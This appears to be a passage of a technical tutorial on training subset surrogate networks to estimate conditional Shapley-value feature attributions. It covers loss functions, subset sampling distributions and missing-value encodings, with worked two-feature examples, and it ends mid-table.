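# Surrogate models for feature attribution: training one network to predict a model's output from any subset of its inputs

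## Why feature attribution needs a model that can run with inputs missing

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or *feature*, a number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose a hospital model puts one patient's risk of death at 30 per cent, where the average patient's is 10. An attribution might assign 13 of the 20 extra points to the patient's age and 7 to blood pressure. Many methods calculate these numbers by removing features and recording how the prediction changes, but most models cannot run on part of an input. One remedy is a *subset surrogate*, a neural network trained to reproduce the output of the *original model*, written f, from whichever features are available.

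A linear model's prediction is a sum, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, so the term $\beta_i x_i$ is an obvious candidate for feature $i$'s contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this term involves an implicit comparison with an otherwise identical input in which $x_i$ is zero. Tree ensembles and deep networks have no such term for each feature.

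### The Shapley value

The most popular rule for these harder cases comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who had earned it. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up for work that day. To find what employee i deserves, take every group S that lacks i, ask how much the profit rises when i joins, and average:

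$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here D is the set of all d players and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when all d players arrive in random order. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is therefore player i's average effect over all orders of arrival. In feature attribution the players are features, and v(S), the *value function*, is the prediction when only the features in S are visible.

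The hospital figures above come from four such values. Suppose the prediction is 10 per cent with neither feature, 20 with age alone, 14 with blood pressure alone and 30 with both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 13. Blood pressure adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 7.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties. The attributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), the gap between the prediction with all features visible and the prediction with none visible. Two features that always change the prediction by the same amount get the same credit, and a feature that never changes it gets none. If two games are added together, each feature's attribution in the combined game is the sum of its attributions in the original two.

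Some attribution rules need fewer subsets, such as removing each feature on its own from the full input, which takes only d. But Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) warn in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme, that this can give near-zero scores to every member of a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. When any one of them is removed, the others still carry its information. The Shapley value avoids this by measuring the effect of adding each feature to every possible set of the others, so it needs v(S) for every subset S.

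Shapley's guarantees concern the game v, but don't specify how to get v from a model. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that the formal guarantees of SHAP, the best-known software and framework for Shapley attributions, apply only once the analyst has chosen a rule for missing features, among other things. Two analysts with different rules can get different attributions for the same prediction of the same model, even though both sets of attributions satisfy every axiom.

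### Functions that accept any subset

A neural network expects a number for every input. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), noted that most models "cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values", so they replaced the prediction they could not compute with an expected value.

Covert and colleagues give the general form of what an attribution method needs here. A *subset function* takes an input x and a subset S and returns a prediction, under one condition:

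$$F(x,S)=F(x',S)\quad\text{whenever } x_S=x'_S$$

where $x_S$ stands for the values of the features in S. If two patients agree on every visible feature, F must return the same number for both, whatever their hidden values are. When F also agrees with the original model on complete inputs, so that F(x, D) = f(x), it is a *subset extension* of f. Fix the patient x, let S vary, and F supplies the value function.

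Some well-known methods fail the condition that a removed input must not affect the output. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large, smooth shapes in place, so a blurred mountain still influences the output. LIME, a popular explanation tool, replaces a removed category in tabular data with one drawn from all the others, so the replacement depends on the value it was supposed to hide.

The condition doesn't specify which number F should return. Several candidates exist, and they differ in how much computation they need and in what they measure.

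### Ways to take a feature away

The method that needs the least computation is to leave the model f as it is and replace each missing input with a fixed value, such as zero, a grey pixel or the feature's mean. This takes no training and one run of f per subset. The attributions then compare the input with a single reference input, so they are only as meaningful as that reference. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that includes a person's gender as a 0/1 variable. With zero as the fill-in value, gender receives an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the reverse coding, although the two models make identical predictions. In images, a pixel that already matches the fill-in colour can never receive credit.

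*Marginal removal* replaces the single reference with many. It keeps the visible values, fills the missing slots with values from other rows of the data, runs f on each of these hybrids and averages:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Each subset costs as many runs of f as there are background rows. According to Covert and colleagues this is the default in the SHAP software. It suits a developer who wants to know which inputs the function f actually responds to, since a feature that f ignores gets exactly zero.

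Its weakness is that the hybrids may not resemble anything real. For example, the states of Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection, settle onto a thin surface in the space of those variables. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that filling in the variables independently will typically produce points off that surface, which can potentially lead to misleading explanations. Similarly, according to the malware study, removing one feature from an executable file's description may leave a description that no possible file would match.

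The *conditional expectation* confines the average to plausible cases:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional expectation is the model's average output over real data that share the visible values. It measures what the visible features reveal about the prediction, directly or through other features associated with them. It can therefore give importance to features the model does not use, which some users dislike. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should behave this way. Covert and colleagues support the conditional expectation by proving that it is the only way to extend a model to subsets of its inputs that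 is compatible with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data.

The conditional expectation of f given the visible features is also much harder to compute than the alternatives. The simplest estimate averages f over the rows that match the visible values, but few people in a dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and often the only match is the person whose prediction is being explained. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet gives more matches when height is the only visible feature, but matches become scarce again as more features become visible. Decision trees allow a shortcut. When a split uses a missing feature, we can follow both branches and weight them by how many training rows went down each. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists this method among the three most common conventions, but it is only a rough approximation and works only for trees.

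The remaining approaches are all attempts to estimate the conditional expectation by training something.

One can train a separate model for each subset S. Lipovetsky and Conklin did this with linear models in 2001, and later researchers extended it to other kinds of model. In these versions, each model learns to predict the true labels using only the features in S. If all the models were optimal, their outputs would equal the conditional expectation. In practice they are not, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of f, since f plays no part in it except when all features are present. A variant addresses this by fitting each model to the outputs of f. Olsen and Christensen use this variant in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), and they report that separately trained models quite consistently gave the best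 estimates in an earlier comparison. The method needs one model per subset, so they reduce the computation by using TabPFN, a pre-trained network that takes a table of examples as part of its input and doesn't need retraining for each new subset. Even then, a dataset with 14 features took up to three days on a graphics card.

A *generative model* learns to produce plausible values for the hidden features, given the visible ones. One then runs f on many of these completions and averages the outputs. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) does this with a single network for all subsets. Because the generator is trained without using f, anyone can reuse it to explain other models of the same data. But each subset requires many samples and as many runs of f, and it is difficult to check whether the completions are right for every pattern of missing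 values.

The subset surrogate, g, does not need to generate completions. It is trained on inputs in which random features are hidden and replaced by a *missing-value code* such as zero, and its target is the output of f on the complete input. With a suitable loss, training pushes g towards the conditional expectation. Frye and colleagues present this approach alongside the generative one in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). After training, a single run of g gives v(S), with no sampling. However, each new original model needs a new surrogate, and any error in g carries over into the attributions. Chen and colleagues consider the generative and surrogate approaches the most promising available, and the surrogate the simpler to train. They acknowledge that neither can be checked against the true conditional expectations outside simple synthetic data, because those expectations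 are unknown.

Finally, hiding random inputs while training the original model removes the need for a second network. The model learns to handle missing features itself, so the explanations describe the same model that makes the predictions. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, built an electricity-demand forecaster this way, with an attention mechanism that drops absent groups of features. They report that training took two to ten times as long as for the comparison networks, and that the forecast error was about 1 per cent higher than an ordinary Transformer's (265.9 megawatts against 263.1 on German grid data). One explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard sampling method applied to the ordinary Transformer. The approach looks worthwhile for anyone about to train a model, but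 it doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

### How many subsets there are

A set of $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets. Ten features give 1,024 subsets and fourteen give 16,384, so statisticians can still compute exact Shapley values on small tables. A common vision transformer cuts an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. If each of the 196 patches counts as a feature, there are $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$.

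The number of subsets causes two difficulties. The first is that the Shapley formula has far too many terms to sum, which sampling handles reasonably well. Kernel SHAP, for instance, evaluates v on a limited number of random subsets and recovers approximate Shapley values by weighted linear regression. Sampling doesn't solve the second difficulty, which is that every sampled subset still needs a value, and each subset has its own conditional distribution of missing features given visible ones. Nobody can prepare models in advance for just the subsets that will come up, because two random samples of patches from an image, each about half the grid, will almost never be the same. Grouping inputs, as Hertel and colleagues do, shrinks the exponent but gives attributions only for whole groups.

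Covert and colleagues write that a surrogate "circumvents" the task of modelling exponentially many distributions. It does remove the need for exponentially many models, but the number of subsets stays the same. A billion training examples, each with its own random subset of the 196 patches, would cover at most one subset in $10^{50}$. A surrogate for images therefore has to give good values for patterns of missing patches that never occurred in training, and only experiments can show how well it generalises to them.

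### The other surrogates

In most writing on explainable AI, a "surrogate model" is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, that imitates a complicated one and serves as the explanation because people can read it. LIME, the standard example, fits a simple model to the behaviour of f near one input, and if that model is linear, its coefficients serve as the attributions. A subset surrogate, by contrast, is usually a deep network as hard to read as f itself. Getting attributions from it requires another procedure, such as applying the Shapley formula to its outputs on many subsets.

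Another use of "surrogate" is closer to this one and easier to confuse with it. *ShaplEIG* (2026) applies the word to a model fitted to the values v(S) of a single game in order to extract Shapley values from the model, with Kernel SHAP's linear regression as a special case. Such a model takes only the subset as input and covers only one prediction. A subset surrogate also takes the visible feature values and works for any input, and it can supply the values of v needed to fit the other kind of model. Olsen and Christensen remark in a footnote that "amortized regression" might be a more accurate name for the subset surrogate, but they keep "surrogate" for consistency with earlier work.

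## One network for all subsets: the training loss and what it converges to

Training a subset surrogate requires the original model f, a collection of inputs and a subset distribution p(s), where s is the subset S written as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each visible feature. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw an input x from the data and run f on the whole of it. The output f(x) is the training target.
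2. Draw a subset s from p(s), without regard to x.
3. Write the missing-value code into the slot of every feature that has a 0 in s.
4. Run g on the altered input and calculate a loss ℓ, which grows as g's output moves away from f(x).
5. Change the weights of g slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights of f stay as they are.

In practice, each round uses a batch of inputs, each with its own subset. Since f(x) does not depend on s, you can run f once on every input, store the outputs and reuse them with new subsets throughout training. Training doesn't require labels. It also doesn't require gradients of f, so f can be a tree ensemble or a model running on someone else's server.

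Over many rounds the algorithm minimises the average loss, which Covert and colleagues write as

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\ell\bigl(g(X_S),f(X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $g(X_S)$ is shorthand for the output of g when only the features in S are visible.

Olsen and Christensen present the same idea as a way of preparing a dataset. They copy each row once for every subset of features except the empty and complete ones, set the missing features to zero, add indicators for which features are missing, and give every copy the same target f(x). This makes six copies of each row with three features and 16,382 with fourteen, so a table of 1,000 rows with fourteen features grows to about 16 million. For larger problems they suggest training on a random sample of these rows, and the five steps above amount to drawing that sample one batch at a time.

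The value v(S) should be the average output of f over inputs that share the visible values. In step 1, however, the target for g is the output of f on a single input, part of which is hidden from g. Training still leads g to the average because the same visible values recur with different hidden ones.

### A model with two features

Take a model with two binary features that usually agree:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of the data | f |
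|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The input to explain is (1,1), where f outputs 0.9. When training hides $x_2$ in an input with $x_1=1$, g receives a 1 and a missing-value code, whatever $x_2$ was. Of these cases, 80 per cent come from (1,1) and have the target 0.9, while 20 per cent come from (1,0) and have the target 0.5. The input to g is identical in both, so g has to give both the same output. Under squared error the best choice is the mean:

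$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=0.82$$

This is the conditional expectation of f given $x_1=1$. The same calculation gives 0.78 when only $x_2=1$ is visible and 0.48 when neither feature is. When both features are visible, there is nothing to average, so g should reproduce 0.9.

The Shapley values follow from these four numbers. Feature 1 raises the value by 0.34 if it is added first and by 0.12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.23. Feature 2 raises it by 0.30 or 0.08, which averages to 0.19. The two Shapley values add up to 0.42, the difference between the value with neither feature (0.48) and the value with both (0.9).

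Marginal removal gives different values because it ignores $x_1$ when it fills in $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is 1 in only half the dataset, the value with feature 1 alone drops from 0.82 to 0.70. The value with feature 2 alone drops from 0.78 to 0.60, and the Shapley values become 0.26 and 0.16. The conditional Shapley values are closer together because each feature partly predicts the other.

In this example, every pattern of visible values occurs often enough for g to learn its mean. Continuous values rarely repeat exactly, which is the problem with the person 5.879 feet tall. A network avoids this problem by giving similar outputs to similar inputs, so people of about the same height contribute to the same average. Its architecture and training implicitly determine how widely it averages, so nobody explicitly chooses a tolerance such as 0.025 feet.

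### Why one network is enough

The generative approach has to learn the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. If 100 binary features are hidden, that distribution assigns a probability to each of $2^{100}$ combinations. The surrogate doesn't need to learn this distribution because v(S) is a mean, so g only has to learn one number, or one number per class, for each pattern of visible values.

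There are still exponentially many means to learn, but g uses the same weights for all of them. Each training step uses one subset per input, and the weights it changes also affect the output for every other subset. For example, what g learns about the effect of age when age and blood pressure are visible can carry over to when body weight is visible too. As a result, g can return a sensible value for a subset that never came up in training.

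Sharing one network across subsets can also hurt, since a change that improves the output for one subset may worsen it for another. Covert and colleagues expect separately trained models to approximate the conditional expectation best, because each has a relatively simple task. Olsen and Christensen cite a comparison that fits this expectation, but training a separate model for each subset is practical only for tables with few features.

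A trained surrogate also needs much less computation than marginal removal. With 100 background rows, an explanation that samples 1,000 subsets takes 100,000 runs of f under marginal removal, but 1,000 runs of g with the surrogate. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues compared the surrogate with their own generative method and found that the surrogate needed roughly a tenth of the model evaluations for the same statistical precision.

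The Shapley formula still sums over every subset. Chen and colleagues note that calculating Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known general method grows explosively with the number of features. With 20 features, explaining one prediction exactly takes about a million runs of g, and for images one must still sample subsets.

### Squared error

The example found the mean by arithmetic. The general result needs two steps.

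In the first, the loss splits by subset. Step 2 of the algorithm draws s without regard to x, so the average loss is a weighted sum with one term for each subset:

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\sum_s p(s)\,\mathbb{E}_X\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

The independence of s and x matters here. If the choice of subset depended on the input, the subset itself would carry information about the hidden values, and g would learn a different average.

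Next, fix a subset S and particular visible values $x_S$. Let c be the output of g for them, and let μ be the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Write $f(X)-c$ as $(f(X)-\mu)+(\mu-c)$ and square it. The cross term is $2(\mu-c)(f(X)-\mu)$, which averages to zero because f(X) deviates from its own mean by zero on average. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid x_S\bigr]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid x_S\bigr)}_{\text{unavoidable variance}}+\underbrace{(\mu-c)^2}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

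The variance doesn't depend on c, and the fitting error is zero when c = μ and positive otherwise, so the best output is the conditional expectation μ. This holds for any S and any visible values, so a g that minimises the whole loss returns the conditional expectation everywhere.

The unavoidable variance means that a perfect surrogate still has a positive loss. With only $x_1=1$ visible in the example, the ideal output 0.82 misses the target by 0.08 in four cases out of five and by 0.32 in the fifth, so the squared-error floor is

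$$0.8\times0.08^2+0.2\times0.32^2=0.0256$$

This makes a bad surrogate hard to recognise from its loss. If g outputs 0.85 instead of 0.82, the loss rises only from 0.0256 to 0.0265. The Shapley values change more, from 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.245 and 0.175. In general, if g is within ε of the conditional expectation for every subset, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the correct one, because a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v. But the loss alone isn't enough to determine ε. Chen and colleagues list how imperfect surrogates affect the attributions as a question for future work.

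The loss can still be used to compare surrogates. The variance depends on f, the data and p(s), but not on the surrogate, so any difference in loss between two surrogates on fresh data is due to fitting error. Frye and colleagues use the same squared error to score the values from their generative method, so the two approaches can be compared without knowing the true conditional expectations. Losses measured under different p(s) are not comparable. In the two-feature example, a perfect surrogate has an average loss of 0.0473 when all four subsets are equally likely and 0.0288 when training draws only the two subsets with one visible feature.

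The same averaging works for other sources of noise. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that outputs Shapley values for an agent's behaviour and can be trained without a learned value function. For each subset S, this method picks one recorded state that matches the visible features and uses the agent's behaviour there as a rough estimate of v(S). Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out because the network is fitted to so many of them. The method needs exact matches among the recorded states, which can be found in small puzzles and grid worlds.

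### KL divergence

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, a method for producing Shapley values with a trained network, fit their surrogate by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_y f_y\log\frac{f_y}{g_y}=\sum_y f_y\log f_y-\sum_y f_y\log g_y$$

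where $f_y$ and $g_y$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class y. The sum $\sum_y f_y\log f_y$ does not involve g, so training affects only the other sum. Fix the visible values and average that sum over the hidden ones. Since $g_y$ is the same for all of them, the average acts only on $f_y$ and turns it into its conditional expectation $\mu_y$. What remains to minimise is

$$-\sum_y \mu_y\log g_y=-\sum_y\mu_y\log\mu_y+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,g)$$

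A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at g = μ, the same conditional expectation as for squared error. μ is a valid output for a classifier because an average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution.

Covert and colleagues prove this for the soft cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_y f_y\log g_y$. This loss differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on $g$, so the two have identical gradients and lead to the same surrogate.

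The loss has a floor here too. For given visible values, the floor is the average divergence of f from μ, which is about 0.073 in the example with $x_1=1$ visible. Averaged over the data, it measures how much information the hidden features would add about the class if we drew the class at random from f's probabilities.

Squared error and KL divergence have the same ideal surrogate but penalise departures from it differently. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5 and g outputs 0.509, or the correct probability is 0.01 and g outputs 0.001. The squared error is 0.000081 in both cases, but the KL divergence is almost 90 times larger in the second, where g is wrong by a factor of ten. With limited capacity, a surrogate trained on KL divergence will therefore tend to fit the probabilities of rare classes more closely. This matters most to analysts who take the logarithm of the surrogate's output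 before calculating attributions.

### Losses that lead to other quantities

Some equally natural losses do not train the surrogate to predict the conditional expectation. The table shows what an ideal surrogate outputs under each loss, in general and for the example where only $x_1=1$ is visible.

| Loss | What g converges to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probabilities | Mean of f | 0.82 |
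| KL(f‖g), or cross-entropy against f's probabilities | Mean of f | 0.82 |
| Absolute error | Median of f | 0.9 |
| KL(g‖f), or squared error on log-odds (two classes) | Probability with the averaged log-odds of f | 0.853 |
| Cross-entropy against true labels | True probability of the class | Depends on the labels |

*Absolute error.* If the output c increases slightly, the absolute error grows in the cases where f is below c and shrinks in those where f is above it. These changes balance at the median, where the expected error is lowest. Raising c from 0.82 brings it closer to the target in 80 per cent of cases and further away in 20 per cent, so the loss keeps falling until c reaches 0.9. The 20 per cent of inputs with an output of 0.5 don't affect this result.

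The effect on the attributions is considerable. With feature 2 alone the median is also 0.9, so whichever feature is added second changes nothing, and the two features receive equal credit. The amount of credit is undetermined, because when no features are visible, every number between 0.3 and 0.5 is a median of f. Each feature's Shapley value could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.3.

Medians also lack a useful property of means. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so with conditional expectations, the attributions for the average of two models are the averages of their separate attributions.

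The log-odds of a probability p are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.197 for p = 0.9. If we fit g to the log-odds of f with squared error, g converges to their mean by the earlier proof. In the example, the mean is 0.8 × 2.197 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.758, which converts back to a probability of 0.853.

Reversing the KL divergence has the same effect. With g in front, the expected loss for given visible values is

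$$\sum_y g_y\log g_y-\sum_y g_y\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log f_y(X)\mid x_S\bigr]$$

and the logarithm now applies to f before the averaging. The minimum, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, is

$$g_y\propto\exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\log f_y(X)\mid x_S]\bigr)$$

With two classes, the log-odds of this g equal the average of f's log-odds. Passing the two distributions to a KL function in the wrong order therefore produces a surrogate that trains without visible problems but converges to 0.853 instead of 0.82.

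The gap of three percentage points grows when f is very confident. If f(1,1) rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the mean with $x_1=1$ visible becomes 0.899. The averaged log-odds correspond to 0.996, although one input in five still has an output of 0.5.

Averaged log-odds are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to explain a model on the log-odds scale, where the output of a logistic regression is a sum of terms. In that case g has to be trained on log-odds directly, because training it on probabilities and converting its output afterwards gives a different result. The log-odds of the average probability, 0.82, are 1.516, while the averaged log-odds are 1.758. The attributions add up correctly in either case, so the analyst can't tell from their sum which of the two was used.

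*True labels.* If the target in step 1 is the recorded outcome instead of f(x), the same proof shows that g converges to $p(y\mid x_S)$, the true probability of the outcome given the visible features. As with separate models trained on labels, this matches the conditional expectation of f only if f is optimal. Otherwise the values describe the data and leave out the model's mistakes. Suppose f outputs 0.9 at (1,1), where the outcome occurs in only 70 per cent of cases, but is right at (1,0). A surrogate trained on labels converges to 0.66 with only $x_1=1$ visible and to 0.7 with both features visible. Its values therefore don't reflect the overconfidence that an analyst might be trying to explain.

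The outputs of f are also a less noisy target than labels, even when f is perfectly calibrated. With $x_1=1$ visible, 82 per cent of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The outputs of f have the same mean but a variance of 0.0256, almost six times smaller, so g should learn the mean from fewer examples.

### Which subsets to draw

The subset distribution p(s) only weights the terms of the loss. If g can adjust its output for each subset without affecting the others, it minimises the loss by minimising every term separately, and multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change where its minimum is. Jethani and colleagues therefore state that the choice of p(s) does not affect the optimum. Covert and colleagues say that any distribution covering all subsets should suffice, "at least in principle".

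This result depends on three conditions. Every subset must have positive probability under p(s), and the visible values must occur in the data, because the loss does not constrain g on inputs that training cannot draw. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* limits its own guarantee in the same way, to states and subsets that training can draw. The code for missing values must also be unambiguous. If zero means "missing" but is also a real value, two different subsets can produce the same input to g, which then returns a compromise between two conditional expectations.

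A real network shares its weights across subsets and trains for a limited time, so its outputs for different subsets are never fully independent. Suppose a surrogate for the two-feature model has so little capacity that it must return the same number for $x_1=1$ alone and $x_2=1$ alone, where the correct values are 0.82 and 0.78 respectively. If training draws the two subsets equally often, the best compromise is 0.80. If it draws $x_1=1$ alone nine times as often as $x_2=1$ alone, the best compromise is 0.816, and nearly all the error falls on the rarely drawn subset. Larger networks face a milder version of this trade-off.

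Making every subset equally likely, the obvious choice, covers subset sizes badly when there are many features, because it amounts to tossing a coin for each one. For 196 image patches, about 99.8 per cent of draws leave between 77 and 119 patches visible. The Shapley formula gives every size of S the same total weight, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order of arrival. More than three quarters of that weight falls on sizes that coin-toss training almost never covers.

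Covert and colleagues therefore draw the size first, with every number from 0 to d equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. Frye and colleagues draw subsets with the weights of the Shapley formula itself, which also makes the sizes equally likely, up to d − 1. Jethani and colleagues use the *Shapley kernel*, the weighting under which a linear regression on the values v(S) returns the Shapley values:

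$$p(s)\propto\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\qquad\text{for } 0<|S|<d$$

It favours very small and very large subsets. For 196 patches the three options differ widely:

| Subset distribution | Chance of exactly 1 visible patch | Chance of exactly 98 |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets equally likely | about $2\times10^{-57}$ | 5.7% |
| All sizes equally likely | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Shapley kernel | 8.6% | 0.17% |

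The kernel gives zero probability to the empty and complete subsets, so v(∅) and v(D) need separate treatment. Jethani and colleagues chose this kernel because the next stage of their method also samples subsets from it, and they wanted the surrogate to be most accurate on those subsets. The same reasoning applies to other attribution rules. For example, removing one feature at a time requires g only for the d subsets that are missing a single feature, so g can be trained on those alone.

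## Filling missing inputs with zero, and other ways to mark them

The simplest way to mark a missing input is to set it to zero. The original model treats that zero as an ordinary value, so f returns its prediction for a patient with a blood pressure of 0 or a photograph with a black square. A surrogate is trained with zeros in place of real values, so its output averages over the values they replaced. The survey by Covert and colleagues lists these two practices as different ways of removing features. Occlusion and RISE, two methods for explaining image classifiers, feed zeros to the original model, and L2X and REAL-X, which look for a small set of important features, use a surrogate.

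Feeding the unchanged model a more realistic value than zero doesn't solve the problem. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to x² plus noise. When x is missing, the best prediction is the average of x², which is 1/3, but the correct model outputs 1/4 if x is filled with its average, 1/2. The same happens with most curved functions, because their average output differs from their output at the average input. A model trained on filled data can avoid the error by learning to output 1/3 whenever it receives the fill value.

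### When zero has two meanings

The surrogate receives only the filled vector, z. By the same argument as before, its best output under squared error or KL divergence is the mean of f over all training cases that produce z:

$$g(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid Z=z\bigr]=\sum_S P(S\mid Z=z)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=z_S\bigr]$$

The sum covers every subset S that could have produced z. If the missing-value code ensures that S can always be identified from z, the sum has only one term, and g converges to the conditional expectation. With zero filling, each zero in z may be either the code or a real value, so the sum for a vector with k zeros can have up to $2^k$ terms.

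The two-feature model from the previous section has this problem because both its features are binary. Its outputs are 0.1 at (0,0), 0.3 at (0,1), 0.5 at (1,0) and 0.9 at (1,1). Suppose training uses zero filling and draws all four subsets equally often. The vector (1,0) then arises in three ways:

| Original input | Visible features | Relative weight | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | $x_1$ only | 0.4 | 0.9 |
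| (1,0) | $x_1$ only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | both | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best output for (1,0) is therefore (0.36 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 0.6 = 0.767. The correct value with only $x_1=1$ visible is 0.82, but the complete input (1,0) lowers the average. The same calculation gives 0.700 for (0,1). The vector (0,0) arises in nine ways, including all four subsets of the input (0,0), and its mean is 0.283. Only the complete input (1,1) produces the vector (1,1), so g returns the correct value of 0.9 for it.

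For the input (1,1), this leads to the following values and attributions:

| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.23 and 0.19 |
| Surrogate with zero filling | 0.283 | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.9 | 0.342 and 0.275 |
| Unchanged model fed zeros | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 and 0.30 |

The surrogate comes closer than the unchanged model, but it still overstates both attributions by almost half. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because these are the outputs of the best possible network for this encoding.

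The errors are larger for inputs that contain zeros. Removing a feature that is already zero leaves the filled vector unchanged, so v(S) is the same with and without that feature for every S, and its Shapley value is zero. At (1,0) the correct Shapley values are 0.33 and −0.31, since learning that $x_2$ is 0 lowers the expected prediction considerably. The zero-filled surrogate gives 0.483 and 0. At (0,0) it gives no credit to either feature, although the correct values are −0.21 and −0.17. Training a surrogate with an ambiguous code therefore does not fix the problem described in the first section, where a pixel that already matched the fill-in colour could never receive credit from an unchanged model.

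An ambiguous code also makes the best surrogate depend on the subset distribution p(s). If training draws only the two subsets with one visible feature, as the Shapley kernel does when there are two features, the complete input (1,0) never occurs. The best output for the vector (1,0) is then 0.82, which is correct when only $x_1=1$ is visible but wrong for the complete input, where f is 0.5. Changing how often training draws complete inputs can move the best output anywhere between 0.5 and 0.82. Two analysts with the same model, data and code but different subset distributions could therefore train perfect networks and still get different attributions.

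We can detect the fault without knowing the true conditional expectations. With every feature visible, g should reproduce f, provided that training included complete inputs. Here the zero-filled surrogate returns 0.767 at (1,0) instead of 0.5. For every subset, the average output of g over the whole dataset should also equal the mean of f, here 0.48, because conditional expectations average to that mean. The zero-filled surrogate averages 0.283 with no feature visible, 0.525 with the first, 0.492 with the second and 0.620 with both. Its loss is 0.0712, compared with 0.0473 for a perfect surrogate under the same p(s). An analyst can look for such a gap by training one surrogate with mask bits and one without, then comparing their losses on fresh data.

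### Mask bits and out-of-range codes

*Mask bits* remove the ambiguity by giving the network the subset s as extra inputs, so a table with d features needs a network with 2d inputs. In the example, the network receives (1,0) with mask (1,0) when only $x_1$ is visible, and (1,0) with mask (1,1) when both features are. It can return 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Each input vector now belongs to a single subset, so the optimal output is again the conditional expectation, whatever p(s) is.

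With mask bits, the number in an empty slot doesn't need to carry any information. *Emputation* (2026), a method for filling gaps in datasets, puts random noise in the empty slots, then feeds the network the result concatenated with a list of which features were observed. One network can then handle every pattern of missing values, because the pattern is part of its input.

An *out-of-range code* needs no extra inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues fill the empty slots with −1, a value they made sure never appears in the data. The filled vector is then (1,−1) when $x_2$ is missing and (1,0) when it is zero, so the optimum is correct again. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, describe the general form of this approach, in which a single regression model receives a fixed-length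 vector with mask values in the empty slots.

Mask bits and out-of-range codes have the same optimum, but they differ in how hard it is to reach. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each input by a vector of weights and adds up the results. Let $w_i$ be the weights for feature i and $u_i$ the weights for its mask bit, which is 1 when the feature is visible:

| Code | Contribution of a visible feature | Contribution of a missing feature |
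|---|---|---|
| Zero | $x_i w_i$ | 0 |
| −1 | $x_i w_i$ | $-w_i$ |
| Zero and mask bits | $x_i w_i+u_i$ | 0 |

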